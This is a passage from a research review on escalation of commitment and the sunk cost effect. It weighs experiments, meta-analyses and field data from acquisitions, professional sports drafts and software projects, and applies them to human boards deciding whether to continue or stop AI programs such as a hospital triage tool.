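Later work gives the waste explanation some support. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* is a registered report, meaning that reviewers assessed the study's plan before seeing its results. It repeated three studies that Arkes published in 1996 and reproduced the findings of two. When participants in one of the successful scenarios rated possible reasons for their decision, minimising waste ranked as the most important. People's stated reasons are not always their real ones, but these participants could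 easily have chosen a more flattering explanation.

### Weaker evidence from the ski trip and the theatre

Arkes and Blumer's ski-trip result looks less secure in light of their own follow-ups. In the original question, 54% of students chose the $100 trip over the $50 trip that they expected to enjoy more. In one follow-up, both trips were radio prizes, so nobody had paid for either, yet 44 of 86 students (51%) still chose the trip worth $100.

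Arkes and Blumer treated this comparison as a test of personal involvement and found no significant difference. The comparison also raises a doubt about the original experiment. If half of students choose the expensive trip when it is free, they may be treating the price as a sign of quality or trying to get the most out of a prize, since they have spent no money that could influence the choice.

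The other follow-up tested whether studying economics reduces the sunk cost effect. Economics students who had covered sunk costs in lectures and their textbook that semester answered the original question in class. Twenty of the 61 chose the $100 trip, compared with 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics and 19 of 59 who had. Studying economics apparently made no difference. But across the three groups only 34% chose the $100 trip, well below the 54% in the first experiment, so answers to the same question can differ considerably between groups of students.

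Arkes and Blumer's theatre experiment used real purchases. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at Ohio University's theatre paid either the full $15 or a price reduced by $2 or $7, chosen at random. Arkes and Blumer later counted ticket stubs from 54 of them. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, and the differences were no longer significant.

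The experiment is appealing because it measured real behavior rather than imagined choices and assigned ticket prices at random, but its statistical results are fragile. In the main analysis, only the half of the season had a significant effect on attendance. The difference between full-price and discount buyers emerged from planned comparisons that tested only for a difference in the predicted direction. It would have missed the usual significance threshold in a test that allowed for either direction. With fewer than 20 people in each group, a few keen theatregoers could have produced much of the difference.

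The plane scenario is still the stronger evidence here, because it concerns new spending on a project and the difference was very large. However, it can't separate the effect of past spending from the effect of being close to completion.

### Whether real money changes the result

Economists prefer experiments in which participants' decisions affect how much they are paid, because imaginary money, such as the $20 million in Staw's experiment, is easy to spend. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, redesigned Staw's experiment using the standard procedures of experimental economics. They varied whether participants were responsible for the first investment, whether the signal about it was good or bad, and whether that signal came with a financial gain or loss.

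Separating the last two conditions was useful because in Staw's story, bad news about the division was also news of a loss, so nobody could tell which of them the students were reacting to. With an AI program, either can occur without the other. Before a triage tool has cost the hospital any money, an audit may show that it misses patients, and a tool that works well may still lose money because the licence is too expensive.

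Martens and Orzen found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and when they had been responsible for the first investment. So responsibility still mattered under economists' procedures, though this finding is less specific than Staw's. Because the experiment did not compare paid and unpaid versions of the same task, it can't show whether real stakes make escalation stronger or weaker.

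A working paper by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), which Białek and colleagues describe, comes closer to that comparison. The same participants showed a sunk cost effect in traditional hypothetical scenarios and a reverse effect in a behavioural task, where past investment made them less willing to continue. The scenarios and the task differed in other ways too, so the stakes may not explain the reversal. Still, people who honour sunk costs on a questionnaire may not do so when acting. Other researchers have struggled to find the sunk cost effect in direct tests, although Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell replicated it in 2021.

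### From a student with a questionnaire to a board with a program

Experience alone probably won't protect overseers from these errors. 80,000 Hours reports in a review of the research that economics professors and people who have taken many courses in business administration and accountancy are good at avoiding the sunk cost bias. Having more business experience did not help. A chief AI officer with twenty years in management may therefore have little advantage over the students, though the hospital's accountant may have some.

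A bigger difference is the information that overseers receive. Staw's students saw five years of profits and losses. A hospital may have three months of error rates, a reassuring presentation from the vendor and complaints from two wards that were short of staff at the time. A committed overseer can explain away ambiguous results more easily, which should make escalation easier, but ambiguity also makes patience more reasonable. The laboratory result can't simply be scaled up, because ambiguity makes it harder to tell whether an overseer has made the error.

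Questionnaire experiments also can't reproduce an overseer's history with a program. The student is "responsible" only for a choice made a few minutes earlier for a fictional company, while an overseer may have promised the minister a national rollout, hired staff for it and defended it in the newspapers. The experiments don't show how such ties combine with the other pressures on overseers. If a student's slight tie changes decisions, an overseer's stronger ties may change them more, but overseers also face auditors, budget limits and colleagues who want the money for something else. A board member with one vote in nine may also feel less responsible than a student deciding alone.

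Dunegan and colleagues tested the advice outside the laboratory, in a functioning organisation. They found conditional support for separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones. This is encouraging for rotation, but the separation did not help in every case, and the organisation was not overseeing modern AI.

A more informative experiment could ask members of real hospital committees to rate two AI vendors. Half the committees would then choose a vendor and write the business case, while the other half would inherit a choice. Some months later, every committee would receive the same mediocre results and vote to expand the tool, keep it without spending more, or stop using it. Because the ratings came before the choice, researchers could compare people who chose a vendor with people who had only rated it highly. They could also see how many committees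 voted to keep the tool without spending more, an option Staw's students lacked.

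## Which conditions make escalation stronger or weaker

Experiments on responsibility and sunk costs disagree, perhaps partly because they put people in different situations. Researchers often look for moderators, conditions that make an effect stronger or weaker, with a meta-analysis, which pools many studies and checks whether those with a certain condition found larger effects. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, because studies that differ in one condition usually differ in others too. None of the studies below observed people overseeing AI programs. Most used invented business decisions or games, and the closest to AI concerned other IT projects.

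### Responsibility and reputation

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled research on the causes of escalation and concluded that a strong threat to the decision-maker's ego, which makes people want to save face, is one of the most powerful. Some other causes may have looked weaker only because few researchers had tested them. PMI's *The psychology of project termination* notes that researchers had studied sunk costs, self-justification and closeness to completion in far more detail than the rest.

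In their review, Sleesman and colleagues also examined whether people reinvest because they are responsible for a choice or because they like it. Preferring the original option increased escalation only slightly, too little to explain the responsibility effect. They then compared studies in which participants made the first decision themselves with studies that assigned one to them. If preference explained the effect, escalation should be greater when people choose for themselves, but there was no difference. Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, point out that the responsibility account also has trouble explaining this result, since making a decision should create more responsibility than being told that one has made it.

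Doerflinger and colleagues tested both explanations with real money in a card game based on poker. Players repeatedly chose between spending points to reveal another card and quitting with the points they had left. In half the rounds of the first experiment, the computer made the early investments. Players were more likely to continue when they had made those investments themselves.

People's tendency to invest in hands they like may explain only part of that difference. In two further experiments, players' stated preferences and their responsibility each made them more likely to continue. Responsible players also continued more often than players who took over from an algorithm that had invested optimally, which made the responsible players' decisions worse.

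In the same experiments, players who were not responsible for the earlier investments, because they had not made them or had not favoured them, were more likely to abandon a good hand too early. A new overseer might therefore be quicker to stop a failing AI program, but also one that deserves more time.

*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* reports a preregistered repeat of Staw's experiment. On average, participants responsible for the earlier choice of division gave that division about $2 million more of the $20 million than other participants did, a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The gap was $2.5 million after good results and $1.4 million after bad ones. That pattern fits a lasting preference for one division better than it fits self-justification, which predicts a larger gap after bad results.

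### Money spent, time passed and work left to do

Roth and colleagues estimated the average sunk cost effect at about half a standard deviation across decisions to use something and decisions to invest further. For further investment, the average was 0.44, but the true effects varied between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.8, even after accounting for the moderators they had coded. If those effects follow a bell curve, past spending makes no difference, or makes people less willing to continue, in roughly three settings out of ten.

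Budgets may explain some of the reversals. Roth and colleagues cite research in which people with a set budget became less willing to invest as they spent more. A hospital that has budgeted $10 million for its triage tool may therefore be reluctant to spend another $3 million after the first $8 million, even if the money would be well spent. Players in the card game were also more likely to quit after several investments than after one, although each new card cost twice as much as the last.

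Escalation may also be stronger for IT projects. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* (Wang and Keil, 2007) pooled 20 experiments and found a large effect overall, which was stronger for IT projects. Of the pooled results, this is the closest to an AI purchase. But with only 20 experiments, the IT and non-IT groups could easily differ in other ways, and an earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Sunk Cost Effect on Project Escalation* (Wang and Keil, 2005), found that results varied between experiments. An AI tool that staff use every day also differs from an unfinished IT system because it produces results that its overseers can check.

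In studies of funding decisions, the sunk cost effect was about one standard deviation larger when there was a long delay between the first and second decisions than when the second soon followed. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 2.0, so the true difference could be small or very large. Roth and colleagues judged the delay partly from phrases such as "several weeks later" in the study materials, so in many cases participants only imagined the time passing. Their experience was quite different from that of a board that has defended a program through three annual budgets.

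Roth and colleagues suggest that elapsed time can itself act as an investment. But projects also tend to receive money continuously, so a study that finds more escalation after two years may be measuring the effect of the extra spending. They propose separating the two effects by studying projects that receive little money between the first decision and the next. An AI pilot that a hospital leaves running at low cost would be a good case.

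The effect of sunk costs is also hard to separate from the effect of being close to completion. In a 1990 experiment by Howard Garland, people's willingness to put more money into a project rose steadily with the share of the budget already spent, but a larger share can also suggest that the project is nearly finished, as in the story of the radar-evading plane. Roth and colleagues warn that their estimates, especially for further investment, may include influences besides sunk costs, so some of the 0.44 estimate may come from the wish to finish.

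### Alternatives and unclear results

Roth and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Northcraft and Neale as evidence that people escalate less when their attention is drawn to opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the money. Dustin Sleesman's advice in *When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do* (2018) follows the same logic. He recommends asking whether to continue or pursue an alternative, which for the triage board might be hiring four more nurses, rather than whether to continue or quit.

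AI programs can make alternatives harder to see. A hospital that introduces an AI triage tool may stop training nurses in the old method, and after two years nobody on the board may remember how well that method worked. The tool is then harder to abandon, and the board may compare it with having no triage at all instead of with the old method. This may increase escalation, but that is a guess because the experiments on alternatives did not include one that had disappeared.

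Unclear results may also strengthen escalation. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) summarises an experiment by Bragger and colleagues with 136 participants. Earlier success made people slower to leave a failing venture, particularly when the feedback was ambiguous. An overseer whose last AI program went well could easily read a mixed report on the next one as early trouble that will pass. That reading will sometimes be right, because a good record is evidence of good judgement, but a vague report makes it hard for the overseer to tell.

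The wording of a report can also affect escalation. In the last of the card-game experiments, players continued more often when the game described outcomes as losses instead of gains. Doerflinger and colleagues cite an experiment with hypothetical investments in which the wording mattered only when people had little background information. A board that reads a full audit may be less swayed by wording than one that sees a single slide about "writing off $8 million".

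### The decision-maker's training and habits of thought

Roth and colleagues expected people who knew economics to resist sunk costs, but found no reliable protection for either kind of decision. For further investment, the effect was 0.37 standard deviations smaller among people familiar with economic decisions. The confidence interval runs from a reduction of 0.93 to an increase of 0.20, so training could help a lot or not at all. The measure of familiarity was also crude, because it counted every business student and manager as familiar.

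Individual studies suggest that people with business or economics training may apply it only to problems they recognise as business problems. Roth and colleagues describe one study in which accountants and MBA students made better decisions than psychology students about whether to continue a property project. In another, bank employees trained in economic decision-making still let sunk costs affect a choice about a holiday they had paid for. A hospital's finance director might therefore reject a bad expansion but insist that nurses keep using a poor tool because its licence is paid until December.

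Age is even less useful for choosing committee members. Older adults showed a smaller sunk cost effect when deciding whether to use something, but Roth and colleagues found no significant effect of age on further investment. Their analysis also used averages in place of many missing ages.

*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) used an unusually clean test to look for differences between individuals. Online workers counted letters in blocks of Latin text to earn a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of $10. They then got an unexpected offer of a free swap for a ticket with a 20% chance of the same prize. Of the 268 who earned a ticket, 23% kept the worse one.

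Some people may dislike giving up what they own, so the researchers gave the worse ticket to another 197 people who had done no counting. Only 7% of them kept it. Ownership therefore accounts for about a third of the 23%, and the work of earning the ticket probably explains most of the rest. AI programs also take a lot of work, and staff who spent six months cleaning patient records for one tool may resist a better one that doesn't need those records.

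Ronayne and colleagues found that people who scored well on cognitive reflection, the ability to check a first impulse before acting on it, were less prone to the effect. Accumulated knowledge, measured with verbal reasoning questions, also predicted people's choices, but skill at abstract puzzles did not. It takes very little arithmetic to see that 20% is better than 10%, so the harder part may be noticing that there is something to work out.

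The Polish replication of Staw's experiment, by contrast, found no link between escalation and cognitive reflection or skill with numbers. Because responsibility had almost no effect in that study, there may have been little for those traits to explain. The two tasks also differ in difficulty. People can find the correct answer to the lottery with a moment's thought, but a board that reflects for an hour on mixed triage data may only find better arguments for what it already wanted to do.

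### Lessons from earlier mistakes

Nickel and colleagues studied how innovation managers, who decide which new products a company develops, behave after getting an earlier project wrong. Most experiments begin with people who have no such history. Across two experiments with a total of 302 participants, some managers had continued a project that then failed, while others had dropped one that later proved promising. All of them then faced a new project that was failing.

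Nickel and colleagues predicted that managers who had quit too soon would escalate more than those who had persisted too long, because people try to avoid repeating a choice they regretted. The prediction held only for some managers. Having persisted too long made managers expect to regret continuing, which reduced escalation among those less concerned with duty and avoiding losses. Having quit too soon made managers expect to regret stopping, which increased escalation among those strongly focused on ideals and gains.

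In an earlier experiment by Gillian Ku, which Nickel and colleagues summarise, people who regretted escalating in one task escalated less in the next. This supports the first half of the account, but the evidence for the role of regret is weaker. The researchers who repeated Staw's experiment also tried and failed to repeat a 2007 finding that responsibility and the possibility of regret increase escalation. The 2007 finding concerned regret within a single project, so the failure to repeat it does not directly contradict the results on managers' earlier mistakes. It is still a reason to trust the results on what the managers did more than the explanation for them.

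If overseers of AI programs react the same way, earlier programs may influence their votes more than the one under review. A ministry that cancelled a translation tool shortly before a neighbouring ministry made the same tool work might be too patient with its next purchase, while one that had just written off a large records system might be too harsh. Such experiences are of little use in judging a new program unless it resembles the old one.

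### Groups and organisations

Boards and committees make many of the decisions about AI programs, but most escalation experiments put one person in charge. *Putting Escalation of Commitment in Context*, a later review by Sleesman and three colleagues, addresses this difference and covers several levels of decision-making. Researchers have found escalation in groups as well as individuals, so giving a decision to a committee does not remove the risk. Studies of companies' investments also support some of the causes first seen in the laboratory.

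Doerflinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which teams of three played financial vice presidents and decided whether to reinvest in a failing project. Some teams read that they had recommended the project themselves, and others read that another team had. Responsibility increased reinvestment, especially when the figures were framed as losses instead of savings. A committee that oversees an AI program can apparently feel responsible as a group for a purchase, even when no single member signed the contract.

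A team's shared feelings can strengthen or weaken escalation. Nickel and colleagues list a simulation with 66 teams in which shared hope increased escalation more than shared fear reduced it. They also list a study in which team recommendations made entrepreneurs, especially experienced ones, more likely to persist with losing projects. Experience may make people better at judging a project but also more willing to back colleagues who believe in it. A chief AI officer with a long career and an enthusiastic team would face both influences.

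### How far publication bias could distort these results

Publication bias arises when studies with striking results are more likely to be published than studies that find no effect. A meta-analysis that pools the published studies will then overestimate the effect, and adding more published studies won't correct this.

Suppose the true sunk cost effect is only 0.2 standard deviations, and researchers run many experiments, each with two groups of 40 people. The estimates will vary widely around 0.2 by chance, and about one in seven will reach the roughly 0.44 needed for statistical significance. If journals publish only those, the average published effect will be about 0.55, nearly three times the true effect and close to the averages that Roth and colleagues found.

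Roth and colleagues searched for theses and working papers as well as journal articles, which should reduce publication bias, but they did not correct their estimates for it. Their only check was a "fail-safe" calculation, which found that it would take 148 missing studies with an average effect of zero to bring the overall average down to 0.2. This offers limited reassurance because the calculation doesn't estimate how many studies are missing, and fewer would be enough if their average effect were below zero.

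Publication bias is still unlikely to explain the whole effect. In the example above, filling a review with 100 significant results would require about 600 unpublished experiments, which is a lot for a specialised field. But researchers can also inflate results without hiding any study, by trying several analyses and reporting one that gives a significant result. A count of missing studies does not capture this.

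Some researchers think the concern about missing studies is exaggerated, but their evidence may not apply to experiments on sunk costs. In *Revisiting the file drawer problem in meta-analysis*, Dalton, Aguinis and colleagues (2012) compared 1,002 correlations from published articles with 1,224 from dissertations and found almost identical averages, 0.2270 and 0.2279. Tables of correlations usually include many pairs of variables that nobody had made a prediction about, so a weak correlation among them would not stop an article from being published. But an experiment on sunk costs typically has one main result, and whether the experiment is published may depend on that result.

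Preregistered experiments offer a better check, but the search by Roth and colleagues ended in 2013 and missed the recent ones. The two large replications of Staw's experiment estimated the effect of responsibility at about 0.4 standard deviations in one and almost zero in the other. A difference that large suggests that results depend on the setting as well as the publication process. The direction of the better-studied effects is therefore more trustworthy than their average size. Claims about moderators are less trustworthy still, because each depends on a fraction of the studies.

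### What the moderators could look like in an AI program

In the table, "measured" means researchers have tested the condition on other kinds of decisions, and "inferred" means its effect is a guess from related evidence. The examples from AI programs are all inferred.

| Condition | Example in an AI program | Likely effect on escalation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the first choice | The officer who bought the tool decides whether to expand it | Stronger | Measured, with mixed replications |
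| Threat to reputation | An executive has promised the minister a national rollout | Stronger | Measured |
| High sunk cost | The expansion proposal opens with the $8 million already spent | Usually stronger, but weaker in some studies with set budgets | Measured |
| Long delay between decisions | The board votes on new money three years after the purchase | Stronger | Measured, often in imagined time |
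| Closeness to completion | Eight of ten departments already have the tool | Stronger | Measured, but hard to separate from sunk costs |
| Visible alternative | The proposal shows how many nurses the same money would pay for | Weaker | Measured |
| Dismantled alternative | Nobody has kept up the old triage method | Stronger | Inferred |
| Vague success measures | The stated goal is to "support staff", with no target for missed cases | Stronger | Measured for ambiguous feedback after earlier success, otherwise inferred |
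| Description in terms of losses | A slide calls holding the program "writing off" the investment | Stronger | Measured |
| Economic training | Accountants sit on the review committee | No reliable effect | Measured |
| Earlier mistake of persisting | The board recently wrote off a failed records system | Weaker for some people | Measured |
| Earlier mistake of quitting | A rival succeeded with a tool that the ministry had dropped | Stronger for some people | Measured |
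| Shared hope in a group | The whole committee is enthusiastic about AI | Stronger | Measured in a team simulation |
| Expected improvement in the technology | The vendor says that the next model will fix the errors | Stronger, though the expectation may be justified | Inferred |

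## Field data from company investments, sport and software projects

Records from companies and sports teams cover real investments, but they are harder to interpret than experiments because people usually pay more for things they expect more from. A hospital that bought an $8 million triage tool when a $2 million one was available probably thought the expensive tool was better. If it keeps that tool longer than other hospitals keep the cheaper one, the reason could be the money it spent or its belief that the tool was better. Researchers have tried to separate these two explanations using data on company acquisitions, professional athletes and software projects. None of their studies covers AI programs, and the closest, a survey of software projects, dates from the 1990s.

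### Companies that paid more by accident

*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) examines company acquisitions whose cost changed after the buyer had committed. When one US company buys another with its own shares, the two often fix the number of shares in a binding agreement and complete the deal about three months later. If the stock market rises in between, those shares are worth more, so the buyer pays more for the same business.

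Suppose a company agrees to buy a $100 million business with ten million of its own shares, worth $10 each. If a general rise in the market then lifts the shares to $10.85, the business costs $108.5 million. The buyer never decided to spend the extra $8.5 million, and the increase doesn't indicate how well the business fits the company. Guenzel therefore used movements in the whole market rather than in the buyer's own share price, which might have risen because investors had learned that the purchase was a good one. In that case, the effect of spending more would again have been hard to separate from the effect of better expectations.

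The data cover 279 acquisitions that the buyers later sold off completely and similar ones that they did not. The median price was $99 million. Guenzel compared purchases from the same year and ranked them by how much the market had changed their cost. Moving from a quarter to three-quarters of the way up that ranking, a cost difference of about 1.3% of the buyer's value, reduced the rate of later sales by 8% to 9%. For comparison, the rate of sales was almost 50% higher in years when the acquired business's industry was in financial distress.

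Better information at the time of purchase can't explain this result, because the price changed after the buyer had signed, and the buyer learned nothing about the business from the change. A rising market could still have affected the company in some other way, so Guenzel ran two checks. Market movements just after completion, too late to alter the price, did not predict later sales. Movements before completion also did not predict sales in deals that fixed the price in dollars and let the number of shares vary. If a rising market made companies keep their acquisitions for some reason other than cost, it should have done so in these cases too.

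Buyers with doubts might also have pulled out when the price rose, leaving only the enthusiasts. But companies withdraw from only about 10% of share deals, and rarely after a market rise. Removing the deals that seemed most likely to collapse made little difference to the estimate.

The two checks cannot rule out that a higher price changed how the company later ran the business it had bought. But Guenzel's results held up after controls for the buyer's debt, performance and access to finance. The effect was also stronger while the chief executive who had made the purchase was still in office, which a change in the business itself would not easily explain.

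The reason executives behaved this way is less clear. They may have disliked accepting the loss, or feared that the board would blame them for it. The effect was no larger among young chief executives, who have the most career left to protect, and this counts somewhat against the second explanation. The effect was about 16% in the smallest quarter of companies and 8% in the largest. Guenzel interprets this as a sign that less sophisticated executives are more prone to the error, but the groups were small, and small companies differ from large ones in many other ways. The effect was about half as large in companies that were short of finance as in those that were not, perhaps because they could not afford to keep a disappointing business.

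Guenzel estimates that higher costs delayed sales by 87 days on average, and that the companies' shares underperformed their industries by 3.9% during the delay. The study does not establish how much harm the delays did, because poor performance may have led the companies to sell, and there were no detailed figures for the cash each acquired business produced. The study measures whether companies kept a business, not whether they put more money into it, which for an AI program is closer to deciding whether to stop it than whether to expand it.

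### Basketball players and the price of a draft pick

Escalation seems unlikely in professional basketball, because everyone can see how well a player performs and statistics arrive after every game. Teams in the National Basketball Association (NBA) choose new players in turn at an annual draft, and the weakest teams tend to go first. Using an early pick on a player commits the team to a high salary and means passing over every other available player. Staw and Hoang (1995), in *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, therefore used a player's place in the draft as a measure of sunk cost.

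Staw and Hoang (1995) found that early NBA draft picks got more playing time than their performance in the previous season justified. Each place earlier in the draft was worth about 23 extra minutes over a player's second season and 14 over his fifth. Early picks also stayed in the league longer, and their teams were less likely to trade them.

Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, expected this effect to disappear under closer examination. They listed several reasons why a sensible team might favour an early pick:

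- Weak teams choose early and also have weak substitutes, so their new players get more time on court.
- Scouts may have seen talent that a player's statistics do not yet show.
- Players chosen in the first round often had guaranteed salaries, so a team saved nothing by dropping them.
- Fans may buy tickets to see a famous newcomer, although Staw and Hoang thought that fame from college would fade within a year or two.

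Camerer and Weber first repeated the original analysis with 229 players from later drafts and got much the same result. The effect also remained in the early seasons when they controlled for the quality of the substitutes, whether a player was a first-round pick, and an independent expert's ranking from before the draft.

Hidden talent was harder to rule out as an explanation. Draft position helped predict a player's performance as late as his fourth season, even after allowing for his earlier statistics, so teams had some reason to consider it. Camerer and Weber therefore forecast each player's performance from both his record and his draft position. Early picks still played more than this forecast justified, but the effect was about half as large and was statistically significant only in the second and third seasons.

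| Extra minutes per season for each place earlier in the draft | Second season | Fifth season |
|---|---|---|
| Staw and Hoang | 23 | 14 |
| Camerer and Weber, using the same method | 22 | 11 |
| Camerer and Weber, allowing for what draft position predicts | 14 | 2 |

If each earlier place in the draft adds 14 minutes of playing time a season, a player chosen ten places earlier would play 140 more minutes over 82 games, or less than two extra minutes a game.

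Even this smaller effect may not come from sunk costs. Camerer and Weber's method relies on teams correctly judging what draft position predicts. If a team is too optimistic about its own picks and learns slowly, it will overuse them at first even if sunk costs don't influence it. The draft encourages such optimism because the team that most overrates a player is also the most likely to choose him. Something similar could happen when hospitals buy AI tools, since the hospital most impressed by a sales demonstration is the most likely to buy.

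In *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?*, Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2013) studied 409 players from the 1995 to 2005 drafts. By then, league rules gave first-round picks guaranteed three-year contracts, while second-round picks negotiated lower salaries, often without a guarantee. The last player chosen in the first round and the first player chosen in the second should be about equally good, but teams commit much more money to the first-round pick. The study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just either side of a cut-off. If sunk costs matter, playing time should drop suddenly between the two rounds.

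Leeds and colleagues found no such drop, and the few significant differences favoured the second-round players. They also found no drop at the end of the "lottery", the earliest picks, which go to the teams that missed the playoffs. They concluded that their findings strongly support the standard economic view that sunk costs do not affect decisions.

That conclusion goes further than the design allows. A test for sudden drops would miss the gradual decline from the first pick to the last that the two earlier studies had measured. Salaries differ by only about 5% at the end of the lottery, so there is hardly any extra sunk cost to detect. The comparison between rounds has a different weakness, because the sample includes only players who spent at least 500 minutes on court in at least one of their first five seasons. A weak first-round player who got 600 minutes because of his contract would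 be in the data, but an equally weak second-round player who stayed on the bench would not. Leaving out such players raises the second-round average for playing time and could hide a real effect.

The same type of comparison gave the opposite result in American football. Keefer's *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in the National Football League* (2017) compared players drafted near the boundary between the first two rounds. It estimated that a 10% higher salary cost led to 2.7 more games in the starting team, although the first-round players were no more productive. Hinton and Sun returned to basketball but used players' current salaries, reasoning that people may forget a draft position but are reminded of a salary every season. They found that the better-paid of two equally good players got slightly more playing time, according to the University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More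 Court Time Than Deserved* (2019). But a team may pay a player more because it knows something good about him that his statistics don't show, so the objection about better information applies here too.

Given the sports studies, sunk costs probably don't have a large, lasting effect in basketball, but a small effect in a player's first few seasons is still plausible. Sunk costs may influence hospital boards more than coaches, because boards get less frequent and less clear feedback, but the sports data cannot show that.

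### Software projects that auditors would have stopped

In 1992, California began building a computer system to handle child support payments, due in 1995 under a $75.5 million contract. The state cancelled it in November 1997, after spending $100 million directly. *Why Software Projects Escalate* (Keil, Mann and Rai, 2000) examined whether such cases were rare or common in software development.

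Keil and colleagues sent a survey to 2,231 information systems auditors, who check on software projects and usually have less at stake in them than the managers do. The 579 who replied answered from memory about past projects. The researchers counted a project as escalated if it was in trouble and kept receiving resources although the auditor thought the organisation should have stopped or redirected it. Experienced auditors put 38% of their last five projects in this category, and 30% of all the projects they had worked on. Half of the escalated projects that auditors described in detail had stayed in that state for at least 15 months.

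These figures do not show how often managers escalate in the strict sense. They rely on auditors' opinions rather than a fresh assessment, and those opinions may have been wrong or influenced by what happened later. Auditors judged that 23% of the escalated projects were completed successfully, compared with 84% of projects that ran smoothly. Some of the escalated projects may have succeeded because managers changed direction, but in others the managers may have been right to persist.

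The survey also counted projects whose managers never received the bad news. Keil and colleagues distinguish a "mum effect", in which staff hide problems from their superiors, from a "deaf effect", in which superiors hear about the problems and ignore them. An overseer who never sees an AI tool's error rates needs better reports, and advice about sunk costs will not help. Surveying auditors may also have distorted the estimate. Auditors may be sent to troubled projects more often, which would make it too high, or work mainly for well-run organisations, which would make it too low.

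Keil and colleagues then tested which theory best distinguished escalated projects from smooth ones. They had randomly assigned auditors to describe either an escalated project or a smooth one, and to report how the main decision-maker had behaved. The best predictor was a wish to finish, which the auditors recognised from attitudes such as "we have come too far to quit now". A model based on this wish and the project's size correctly classified 72% of escalated projects and 81% of smooth ones among held-out projects. A model that used references to past spending instead correctly classified 83% of escalated projects but only 38% of smooth ones.

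Concealing bad news and fearing for one's career also predicted escalation fairly well. The need to justify a decision to oneself did not, but an outside auditor is unlikely to observe that need. Keil and colleagues therefore warn against taking the result to refute self-justification theory.

In the survey, as in many of the experiments, it is hard to separate the wish to finish from sunk costs. "We have come too far to quit now" could refer to either. Keil and colleagues dropped a question about whether the decision-maker felt that there was "too much invested to quit" from their measure of sunk costs, because the answers matched those about finishing too closely.

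The choice of comparison projects is a bigger problem. The smooth projects had gone too well for the auditor to think of stopping them, so nobody had to argue that they had come too far to quit. The phrase may therefore be a sign that a project is in trouble, whether or not its managers are right to continue. Comparing escalated projects with troubled ones that managers had stopped in time would have tested the theories better.

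Software managers have a particular reason to believe that a project is almost finished. Programmers' estimates of progress tend to climb steadily to 90% and then stall, and Keil and colleagues cite projects that stayed "90% complete" for half their duration. An AI tool that handles nine out of ten cases well could also look almost finished, although the last tenth may contain the rare and dangerous cases that take the most work.

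### Why the field effects look smaller

Guenzel's effect converts to roughly 0.05 standard deviations, compared with the average of 0.44 that Roth and colleagues found for decisions about further investment. Most of those experiments compared a large past investment with a small one or none, whereas stock market movements changed the cost of a typical acquisition by only a few percent. A small change in sunk cost should have a small effect, so the two results may reflect the same tendency. The results do not show how a hospital would treat an $8 million tool if it had received it for free.

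The effect appears much larger in the software survey. The odds of escalation were about four times as high when auditors reported that a manager had cited past spending as a reason to continue, which is equivalent to an effect of roughly 0.8 standard deviations. This probably overstates the effect of sunk costs, because managers whose projects were going smoothly had no need to make that argument.

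Sunk costs do not always lead to escalation, even when real money is at stake. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found the reverse effect in the experiment described earlier. They suggest that people who dislike risk and losses, and who consider each decision in isolation, become more cautious after a large investment. The executives in Guenzel's study may have behaved differently because they were spending their shareholders' money and had to live with the purchase for years. Most overseers of AI programs are closer to the executives in both respects.

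Percentages of people who continue a "failing" project are even harder to compare. In an experiment that PMI published, 64% of 482 people with project experience chose to continue a project that was over budget. In the version with the most money already spent, the company had paid $27.5 million and needed another $6 million to finish. If the original forecast still held, the completed project would bring in $32.5 million, $1 million less than its total cost. Stopping would save the $6 million and recover about $14 million in equipment and materials. Even if the company could earn 30% on that $20 million elsewhere, it would end up with $26 million, less than the $32.5 million from finishing, so the participants who chose to continue were right.

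## Replacing the decision-maker

Rotation is the best-known remedy for escalation. If the chief AI officer who bought the triage tool can't judge it fairly, the hospital gives the vote on expansion to somebody else. Researchers have not tested this on AI programs, but they have tested it on students and on managers at an engineering firm, and have looked for its effects in the records of banks and other companies. A new decision-maker is often less committed to the old course, but the difference may not last, and a successor can also make the opposite mistake of abandoning a course too early.

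### After the successor's first vote

Someone who takes over an AI program will make many decisions about it, but most experiments on responsibility stop after one. In *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) examined whether a handover still helps when the decisions continue. The first of their two experiments found no evidence that the benefit was stable over time, so newcomers' initial advantage may disappear later. Because of that result, an online atlas of replications lists the paper as a mixed replication of Staw's experiment. Chulkov and Barron cite the paper as a reason to question whether reassigning responsibility works.

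One possible reason is that successors soon have decisions of their own to defend. Suppose a new chief AI officer inherits the triage tool in January and agrees in March to add two departments. If a September audit finds poor results, she is partly responsible. A hospital could ask the newcomer to make only one decision, or hand the program to someone new before each major expansion, but every handover takes time and loses knowledge.

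### Less attachment to the old goal

Lee, Keil and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment*, gave business students a minute to circle as many of the a's in a passage as they could. Some students set their own goal, as a percentage of all the a's, and others received a goal from the researchers. The rest circled nothing and learned that they were replacing someone who had set a goal and missed it. The researchers matched students in threes so that each inherited goal was the same as one another student had chosen.

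Everyone then divided two more minutes between the original goal and a new goal of circling i's. Students who had set the original goal themselves gave it 71% of the two minutes, those who had received it gave it 60%, and those who had inherited it gave it 51%. In a second experiment with a longer task, average willingness to continue was 85 out of 100 for self-set goals, 76 for received goals and 66 for inherited goals. Only the difference between self-set and inherited goals was statistically significant.

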